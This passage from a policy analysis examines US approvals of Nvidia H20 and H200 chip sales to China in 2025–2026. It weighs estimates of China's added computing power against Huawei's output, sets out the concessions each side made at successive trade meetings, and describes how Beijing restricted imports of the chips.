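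Published estimates of the effect on China differ mainly because of different assumptions about Chinese chip production. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power more than 250 percent above its projected 2026 baseline. The Institute for Progress estimated that a million chips would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Chris McGuire's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that selling China three million chips in 2026 would at least triple the computing power it could add that year.

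| Estimate | H200s sold | Stated effect | Implied Chinese baseline, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 1 million | Four times domestic output | about 250,000 |
| IAPS | 890,000 | Increase of over 250 percent | under 360,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 3 million | At least triples the annual addition | up to 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei alone is much higher than the first two baselines. If it is right, the largest multiples were too high, but sales at the cap would still have given China about as much arithmetic capacity as Huawei, its leading chip company, could produce in 2026. The H200s would also have been easier to use than Huawei's chips.

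The effect on the American lead depends even more on the assumptions. The Institute for Progress compared how much of the computing power made in 2026 would go to American and Chinese companies. With no exports and no smuggling, American companies would get 21 times as much as Chinese companies, or 49 times as much if American companies could fully use Blackwell's 4-bit mode. With unlimited H200 sales, they would get 1.3 to 4.0 times as much, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much with the 4-bit mode.

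These ranges cover several levels of demand, adapted from the Institute's earlier study of the B30A. In the mildest case, China buys 26 percent of the chips Nvidia planned to make, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the next, it stockpiles chips and buys 45 percent. In the most extreme, other American companies also sell to China. For the H200, the Institute assumed that Chinese buyers would spend the same amount but get 70 percent as much computing power, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies.

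None of these scenarios included a cap like the one in the January rule, but the Institute's B30A study allows a rough estimate of the cap's effect. The study put American buyers' supply in 2026 at the equivalent of about 19.6 million H100s and Chinese chipmakers' output at about 630,000, a ratio of 31 to 1. Adding 890,000 H200s to the Chinese side reduces the ratio to about 13 to 1, if American buyers lose no chips as a result. The Institute calculated that smuggling at the 2024 rate, even without legal sales, would have reduced the 31-to-1 ratio to 11.7 to 1.

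Smuggling also makes China's existing stock hard to measure. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had obtained perhaps another 1.2 million through legal purchases and domestic production. With the middle estimate for smuggling, its stock would be nearly 1.9 million, and 890,000 H200s would increase it by almost half.

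### Fixed limits or rising ones

Rhodium Group contrasts the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" limits with a "sliding scale". Under frozen limits, the gap between Nvidia's best chips and those it can sell to China widens as Nvidia's chips improve. Under a sliding scale, the US raises the limit as Chinese chips improve, so Chinese developers can always buy an American chip somewhat better than Huawei's, and Huawei always has American competition.

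By 2025 Huawei offered a chip, the 910C, that scored about two and a half times the main threshold of 4,800, so the fixed limit kept Nvidia from selling a chip as fast as Huawei's. Supporters of rising limits saw this as giving Huawei a market. Supporters of fixed limits could answer that Huawei could not make enough chips to fill that market, and that controls on chipmaking equipment would keep it from doing so. Both policies rely on those equipment controls. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to keep them, and pointed out that a company competing with Huawei would want them kept.

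A rising limit also needs a Chinese chip as its benchmark, and Huawei's chips do not improve steadily. A sliding scale based on the 910C would have allowed chips up to about the level of the H200 in late 2025. But the 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026, scores only half as much as the H200, so a limit slightly above the 950 would have excluded the H200 again. If the 960DT arrives on schedule in early 2027, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth, which would support selling Blackwell. Washington could hardly withdraw a chip every time Huawei released a slower one. It would also need to know how many 960DTs Huawei could make, since a chip that few customers can get should not count for much.

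Rhodium Group also objected that a sliding scale gives Beijing a reason to support Huawei. Every improvement in Chinese chips would give China better domestic chips and also oblige the United States to sell it better American ones.

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software. The code, tools and experience they build up work best with Nvidia hardware, so switching to other chips means redoing much of that work. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

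Epoch AI's account of how Huawei's CANN software could catch up suggests why selling Nvidia chips to China might slow Huawei down. Demanding customers expose faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them and uses what it learns to design better chips. If those customers buy H200s instead, Huawei loses their feedback as well as the sales.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to reduce the economic incentive to build better Chinese chips. It also warns that if Huawei's chips came close to America's, the many Huawei devices already in use abroad would encourage customers there to build entire AI systems around Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington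 think tank, argued that the American ban had furthered Beijing's goal of getting Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, even if they were worse, by leaving them little choice.

ITIF's point also weakens the case for sales. If Beijing wants its companies to use worse chips for the sake of independence, it can restrict the better ones itself. Rhodium Group lists procurement criteria, cybersecurity reviews and energy-efficiency rules among the tools it could use. Beijing can also let companies buy just enough American chips to cover a shortage and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly said that China "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow."

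A sale takes revenue from Huawei only if Huawei could have supplied the customer. If Huawei can already sell every Ascend chip it makes, an H200 sale adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The Institute for Progress relied mainly on this argument. It also considered the objection that a complete American ban might lead Beijing to send more Ascend chips to expert users such as DeepSeek, who would improve Huawei's software fastest. The Institute thought this plausible but too late to prevent, because DeepSeek was already working with Huawei under government pressure. Better software would in any case do little for Huawei if it could not make enough chips.

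Competition could still hurt Huawei by forcing it to lower its prices, even if it sold every chip it made. This effect would be smallest while the chip shortage was worst, and none of the studies measures it.

Selling China a weaker chip also limits the risk less than it seems, because much of the value of AI comes from running models. IAPS estimated that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. Rhodium Group made the same point about the H20, noting that Beijing wanted to spread AI through manufacturing and logistics, which would require enormous inference capacity. Computing power also speeds up research. The Carnegie Endowment noted that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. Military users benefit too, and IAPS cited dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built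 on DeepSeek's models.

### The evidence by late 2026

Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C, 430,000 chips, is far below the few million that officials expected for 2026 when they approved the H200. Huawei probably fell well short even counting every Ascend model, so one of the main reasons for the approval was wrong.

The critics were closer, though some underestimated Huawei. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million units is midway between the Council's median and high forecasts, and at least five times what Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory could support. Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain about 384,000, which makes the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025 look too low.

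Huawei also expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Wu's report for the Financial Times, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million chips gives only $8,000 each, far less than the prices in the table at the start of this section. Either Huawei's prices are lower than analysts think, or it keeps many of the chips for its own cloud business. Its chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is plausible, since Jensen Huang said Nvidia's position there had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

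Huawei grew quickly once Nvidia was gone, as supporters of sales had warned. But this does not show that approving the H200 earlier would have prevented that growth. The first H200s did not reach China until August 2026, largely because of Beijing's own restrictions. Huawei also admitted at its September conference that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In those conditions, most H200 sales would probably have added to Huawei's sales rather than replaced them.

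The software barrier has weakened, especially for inference. Wu reported that Chinese technology companies had placed large orders for the 950PR, a chip designed for one stage of inference. The chip also supports the execution model on which CUDA is based, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips. Huawei has published much of CANN's source code and wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

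Nvidia's chips had been hardest to replace in training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 relied on Western hardware. Epoch AI later found that Chinese developers were using more domestic chips but still chose Nvidia's when they could get them. That preference supports the claim that CUDA is hard to leave, and it means that a large supply of H200s would have gone to companies well prepared to use them.

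Huawei is also starting to compete abroad. It plans to launch a cloud service using Ascend 950 clusters internationally on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A year earlier, the Council had thought China was unlikely to spare scarce domestic chips for foreign data centres. The service may still run on computers in China, and Huawei's chip shortage limits how much capacity it can offer, but the planned launch makes Brookings' concern about foreign customers more concrete.

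Despite this growth, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei's 880,000 is less than 4 percent of that, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950, and Nvidia's next chips will widen that gap to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei has also relied on a stock of foreign memory that should run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

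The case for selling chips to China to take sales from Huawei should get stronger as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. If Huawei can then make more chips than its customers want, an American sale could replace one of its own. But in 2026 Huawei was short of chips, so each H200 was more likely to add to China's computing power than to replace an Ascend sale.

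## What did China give in return?

Even if most H200 sales added to China's computing power, the United States could have benefited overall if it got something valuable in return. American officials named one such thing, the rare earth magnets that Lutnick linked to the H20's return in July 2025. Between May 2025 and November 2026, China also promised soybean purchases, action against fentanyl and much else. The terms below show what each side promised and when, which helps in judging whether China offered any of this in exchange for chips. They come from the two governments' statements, except that the London terms come partly from press reports and the Shenzhen terms come from an interview with Bessent.

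| Meeting | The United States undertook to | China undertook to |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Suspend 24 points of its April tariff for 90 days, keep 10 points and cancel two later increases | Cut its own tariffs to match; suspend or remove non-tariff countermeasures; act against fentanyl ingredients |
| London, June 2025 | Lift "a series of restrictive measures"; keep admitting Chinese students | Review and approve eligible applications to export controlled goods |
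| Stockholm, July 2025 | Continue the tariff suspension | Continue its own |
| Kuala Lumpur and Busan, October 2025 | Cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 points; suspend a blacklist rule and port fees for a year | Suspend its October export controls and port fees; buy soybeans; restrict fentanyl ingredients; end investigations of American chip companies |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Join new boards of trade and investment | Join the boards; address rare earth shortages; buy farm goods and 200 Boeing aircraft; readmit American beef |
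| Washington, September 2026 | Extend the truce to 10 January 2027; pursue tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods; open an AI dialogue | The same, and buy American coal |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | The same |

### Rare earths and the H20

China's Ministry of Commerce imposed its rare earth licensing on 4 April 2025, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The United States restricted the H20 five days later, so the licensing was not retaliation for that restriction.

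Licensing let Chinese officials adjust the pressure by speeding up or slowing down approvals without changing the rule, as Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) noted in *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of ‘de-escalation’*. By June companies had filed hundreds of applications, and officials had approved only about a quarter. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked rare earths, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift. Chinese magnet shipments to Germany halved between March and April.

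At Geneva, China agreed to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). American officials understood this to include the rare earth licensing. But the statement does not mention rare earths, and China could argue that the licensing rule was not a measure against the United States because it applied to exports to every country. The Americans made no matching promise about non-tariff measures, so they could keep the month-old control on the H20.

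China was still slow to issue the licences after Geneva, and Trump accused it of breaking the agreement. On 28 May Rubio announced that the United States would start revoking Chinese students' visas, and Trump told American suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. The two sides met in London on 9 and 10 June.

The Chinese ministry described an exchange in which China would approve eligible export applications and the United States would "in turn" lift "a series of restrictive measures". The ministry did not mention rare earths or say which American measures it meant. The software controls fit the description well, since Washington had imposed them to press China to issue export licences. The phrase could also include the restrictions on the H20, but CSIS's summary of the reported terms covers tariffs and students, not AI chips. The evidence that the H20 was part of the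 deal therefore comes mainly from American officials, especially Lutnick.

Bessent said at the end of June that magnets had not been flowing "as fast as previously agreed". By his account, China had already agreed to supply the magnets before it promised them in London. Washington gave up the software controls and the visa threat, and probably the H20 control, partly to get China to do what it had agreed to in May.

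### The October truce

In August the two governments extended their tariff truce in the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). But on 29 September the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which applied its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths and related technology. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, according to Pillsbury.

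Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, presented several of the terms as pairs. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China would suspend its October controls for the same period. Each side would also suspend its port fees on the other's ships.

On other points the American list went much further than China's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures and to "study and refine specific plans", which left the April licensing in place. The White House also gave exact tonnages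 for soybeans, while MOFCOM referred to "expanding agricultural product trade".

Neither list includes the H20 or any other AI chip. The White House did list China's promises to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain and to help restore exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes simple chips used in cars and many other products.

The Affiliates Rule was the only American export control in the October terms, and it was much more clearly traded for a concession than the H20 controls were. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) set out the exchange. When the American suspension took effect in November, the ministry called it "an important step" in carrying out the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

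### The meetings of 2026

The H200 rule had been in force for four months when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists no chip sales among the results. China promised to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Yttrium and scandium were among the seven rare earths that China had put under licence in April 2025, so the "de facto removal" of controls announced that October had evidently not solved the problem. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that MOFCOM confirmed some of the American account. The new Board of Trade handles only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to rule out advanced chips.

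China also agreed to buy at least $17 billion worth of American farm goods a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans it had promised in October. It had bought $38 billion worth of American farm goods in 2022, according to US Agriculture Department figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its purchases fell to $8 billion in 2025, after it stopped buying soybeans in response to Trump's tariffs. If soybeans cost $450 a tonne, the promised 25 million tonnes a year would come to about $11 billion. The two pledges together would then be worth about $28 billion a year, about $10 billion less than China spent in 2022.

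Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the tariff cuts, the truce extension, the AI dialogue and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The White House also said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

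On 9 November China renewed for only two months its suspensions of port fees, export controls on certain minerals and measures against 27 listings of American firms, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). Beijing warned that it might adjust its own tariffs if Washington replaced the US tariffs that American courts had struck down.

### Which concessions had a link to chips?

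A Chinese concession is more likely to have been made in return for chips if both governments said it was, if the timing fits, and if China was not already obliged to make it and did not make it in exchange for something else.

| Chinese concession | Did both governments state a link? | Does the timing fit? | Was it already owed, or given for something else? | Link to chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
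| Rare earth and magnet licences, June 2025 | No; American officials did, but China did not name the chips | Yes; approvals sped up in June and the H20 returned in July | Arguably owed since Geneva; Washington also gave up software controls and visa revocations | Probable for the H20 |
| General licences for rare earths, October 2025 | No | Weakly; the H200 approval came five weeks later | Overlapped with the Geneva and London promises | No direct evidence |
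| Suspension of the October 2025 controls | No | Weakly, for the same reason | Given for suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Unlikely |
| Suspension of port fees | No | Weakly, for the same reason | Given for suspension of American port fees | Unlikely |
| Soybeans and other farm goods | No | Weakly; the pledges came in October 2025 and May 2026 | Mostly restored trade that China had cut during the tariff dispute | No direct evidence |
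| Action on fentanyl ingredients | No | Partly; China added two substances to its controls shortly before the H20 returned | Promised at Geneva; Washington later cut its fentanyl tariff | Unlikely |
| End of investigations of American chip companies | No | Possibly; it came between the H20 licences and the H200 approval | Part of a wider promise to end retaliation | Weak |
| Boeing aircraft and beef access | No | Weakly; four months after the H200 rule | Part of the May 2026 trade package | No direct evidence |

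Even the magnets only partly qualify as something China gave in return for the H20. China clearly exchanged export licences for them for American concessions. American officials counted the H20 among those concessions, but Beijing did not say it was one. NTD took Lutnick's "magnets deal" to refer to the talks in both Geneva and London, which makes it harder to tell when negotiators offered the chip.

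Timing alone is weak evidence that China gave something in exchange for the H20, as its fentanyl promises show. China announced new controls on two fentanyl ingredients in June 2025, a few weeks before Nvidia announced the chip's return. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* had already announced joint action on fentanyl after the Geneva talks. The United States also had a separate 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, so China had good reason to act whether or not it could buy the H20.

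It may also be too strict to expect each concession to have earned something specific in return, since governments often bargain over a package. Renewed H20 sales may have helped keep the whole truce together, in which case they contributed to every later concession, including the soybeans. But so did the tariff cuts, the software and the visas, and the published terms give no way to work out how much the chips contributed.

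### The H200 approval in December

The case that China gave anything in return for the H200 is even weaker. In his December announcement, Trump asked for money from Nvidia but did not mention anything China would do. China had made its main promises five weeks earlier, and the White House's list of what America had promised in return did not include the chip.

Washington and Beijing may have had a private understanding. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed chips in Busan, and China's suspensions were due to last only a year, so Washington had reason to keep relations friendly. But neither Trump's post nor Bloomberg's account of the deliberations describes one.

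The January rule required more than money, but from companies rather than the Chinese government. Its conditions on customer screening and remote access are transparency measures of a kind, but they give the US government no right to inspect Chinese data centres and do not commit China to anything.

Beijing was already discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, so Washington could at least have asked it to promise to allow purchases of the H200. Trump announced no such promise, and Beijing later kept most H200s out of China.

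### Whether AI commitments were part of the bargain

Neither government's version of the October terms limits the chips' military use or includes a Chinese commitment on AI safety or transparency. The American list from May 2026 does not either. The American government had reason to ask for such a limit, or for a way to check where the chips went, because it had originally worried about Chinese supercomputers. Its negotiators may have raised the subject privately, but neither side announced a commitment.

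AI became part of the official agreements in September 2026, nine months after the H200 approval. The two governments agreed, in nearly identical words, to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had recently held a first round of talks, even as Trump publicly rejected restrictions on AI. The agreements require each side to talk but do not limit what either can build or use.

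The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at that summit Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington had been selling chips to obtain Chinese safety commitments. The AI talks were also separate from the economic ones, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

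In November Trump and Xi went somewhat further, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He presented this as a major achievement of the trip. Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. The commitment could mean anything from careful review of each target to one officer's approval of an entire operation.

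The United States does not seem to have traded chips for this commitment. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI. The earlier chip sales might have made Beijing more willing to talk, but so might the tariff truce or China's own worries about AI.

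### Whether China kept its promises

China's record was mixed, and worst on rare earths. After Geneva it delayed the licences that American officials thought it had promised. After London it sped up its reviews, but in late June the ministry would say only that it had approved "a certain number" of applications. American officials were still complaining in September 2026 that deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China did keep its October 2025 controls suspended, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that it had extended the waivers again.

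Bessent said in September 2026 that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on the $17 billion of other farm goods.

Whether China met its first soybean target is less clear. The White House's original list called for China to buy 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025. At $450 a tonne, that would have cost $5.4 billion, but China's soybean purchases for the whole of 2025 came to $3 billion, according to US figures. So China probably did not take delivery of all 12 million tonnes by the end of the year, though it may have signed contracts for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer later described the target as applying to the marketing year, which runs until the end of August and would have given China eight more months.

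By 9 November 2025, China had taken steps to allow Nexperia exports for civilian use, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025). US and Chinese police also cooperated on drug cases, which led to dozens of arrests in both countries, according to Xinhua. The arrests show that China took some action, but not whether the flow of fentanyl ingredients fell.

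### Whether bargaining invited more demands

After the H20's return, the former official Christopher Padilla complained that export controls had become negotiable. If so, Beijing could be expected to press for more concessions, and the October truce seems to support this. Three months after the return, China answered a new American export rule with a much larger threat, and the United States suspended the rule within six weeks.

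China could also offer the same concession on rare earth supply repeatedly, because each time it kept enough control over licences to bring the issue back. It made promises about supply in London, Busan and Beijing, and American officials believed it had made one in Geneva too. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cited analysts who thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026.

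China had restricted rare earths before Washington offered any chips, so it did not need the H20 deal to learn that the pressure worked. In October it wanted the United States to withdraw a new restriction, not to offer better chips. The United States could also still refuse, as it did when it kept Blackwell chips out of the Busan talks. It also tightened chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders as warm at that meeting despite their differences over chips.

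The main defence of the H20 deal is that the United States badly needed the magnets. CSIS reported that the country had no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The American producer MP Materials expected to be making 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year by the end of 2025, less than 1 percent of China's 2018 output. New mines and factories would take years, while car plants were already stopping work. CSIS concluded that China would keep its leverage until other countries had built their own supply chains.

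That is a strong argument for making concessions in London, but not necessarily for allowing H20 sales. Washington also offered tariff cuts, student visas and design software, and China had announced faster approvals by 26 June, more than two weeks before Nvidia said the H20 would return. The United States may have given up more than it needed to, unless negotiators had already promised the chip, in which case breaking that promise might have led China to stop magnet shipments again.

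The rare earth shortage explains the H200 approval less well. China had already suspended its October controls by December, and US officials defended the sale mainly as a way to compete with Huawei. The United States still depended on Chinese rare earths, which gave it a reason to avoid another confrontation, but it tightened its chip controls in November 2026 despite having the same reason not to.

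## Why did Beijing keep most of the chips out?

American officials described the H20's return as part of a trade with China. But by the end of July 2025, China's commerce ministry had denied that Washington lifted the ban at Beijing's request, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The denial is compatible with Lutnick's account of the deal, but it suggests that Beijing did not want to owe Washington anything for the chip. Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying it, and they later kept out most of the much stronger H200s too.

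### The H20 and the question of backdoors

On 21 July, a week after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's Ministry of State Security posted a warning that manufacturers of foreign chips and devices might have built in "backdoors", hidden ways to control a device or collect data from it remotely. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

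The CAC's statement, reported by Xinhua (2025), relied on what Americans had said and did not claim that the agency had found a backdoor. The CAC said that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. The claim about lawmakers was accurate. The Chips Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have added location checks to controlled chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan had just proposed exploring such checks to catch smugglers. The experts' remark, if they made it, was about what Nvidia could build and did not show that the H20 contained this technology.

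Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against adding any. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could let attackers tamper with the system. Much of the post responded to Washington, where some policymakers wanted the same features that the CAC said it feared.

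The summons had little legal force. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and Geopolitechs estimated that Nvidia could be fined at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, under the laws the CAC cited. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened a review of the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of buying them.

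Regulators did something similar with the H20 through unpublished instructions. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms, warning most strongly against using the chip for government or national security work. According to Notebookcheck, the CAC used "window guidance", or informal instructions, to tell companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new orders. It coordinated this with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.

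These accounts of the guidance rely on unnamed sources, but Nvidia's results support them. Its H20 sales under the August licences were a tiny fraction of what its finance chief had thought possible. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia also told Samsung and the chip-packaging company Amkor to stop H20 work.

### Wider action in the autumn

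In September the CAC moved against a second Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that buyers could also use for AI. Nvidia had designed it to comply with American limits and fill the gap left by the H20 ban, according to Gizmodo's *China Bans Nvidia's AI Chips*. The CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. This went further than discouraging new purchases, and Vishnoi and Chan called such a move an escalation in *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*.

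In the same week, China's competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law. Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported that the case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker, which the authority had approved with conditions. Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025) put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the previous year's revenue. If the authority counted only Nvidia's $17 billion in revenue from China, the maximum would be $1.7 billion.

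The competition case probably had more to do with the trade dispute than with keeping chips out. The authority had opened it by 9 December 2024, within a week or so of new American controls on high-bandwidth memory and long before the argument over the H20. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted that the authority announced its finding as American and Chinese negotiators entered a second day of talks in Madrid. The finding did not stop any sales, and according to the White House, China agreed in the October truce to drop such investigations.

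Customs checks affected the chips more directly. By October, China had sent teams of officers to major ports to make sure companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to three people cited in OODA Loop's *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Officers then extended the checks to all advanced chips that breached American export controls, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*. The wider checks in effect helped to enforce the American controls. Before the crackdown, Chinascope reported, customs officials rarely asked where imported chips came from or what they were for, as long as the importer paid the duty.

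### The H200 at the border

By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in all, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. According to reports in early January 2026, Beijing would soon allow some commercial purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000.

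In the week that BIS published its January rule, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the restrictions would last. They were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

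Two weeks later Beijing seemed to relent. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to four people cited in *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, a Reuters story in The Standard. *AI Innovator DeepSeek Added to China's List for Nvidia H200 Chips* reports that DeepSeek received permission too. The industry and commerce ministries had approved the purchases, but the NDRC was still deciding on the conditions. Officials had earlier discussed making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with their H200s. Another source said the terms were too restrictive and companies were not yet placing orders. Huang said Nvidia had not heard of any permissions.

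Some of the delay came from the American side. In early February Nvidia had still not accepted Washington's proposed terms for checking customers' identities, one of the obstacles to a sale to ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). On 24 February a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

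In March Huang said that Nvidia had the approvals it needed from both governments and was restarting production. On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Beijing had not allowed the sales. Senator Coons's office raised this contradiction in a letter (2026). Both men could have been right if Beijing had approved purchases in principle but was holding up imports. According to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, one source told Reuters in May that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that unspecified changes on the American side had partly triggered the shift.

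### What arrived and what stayed in Hong Kong

By July Beijing was offering less than it had in January. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the total might be under 200,000. That month BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that exports had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

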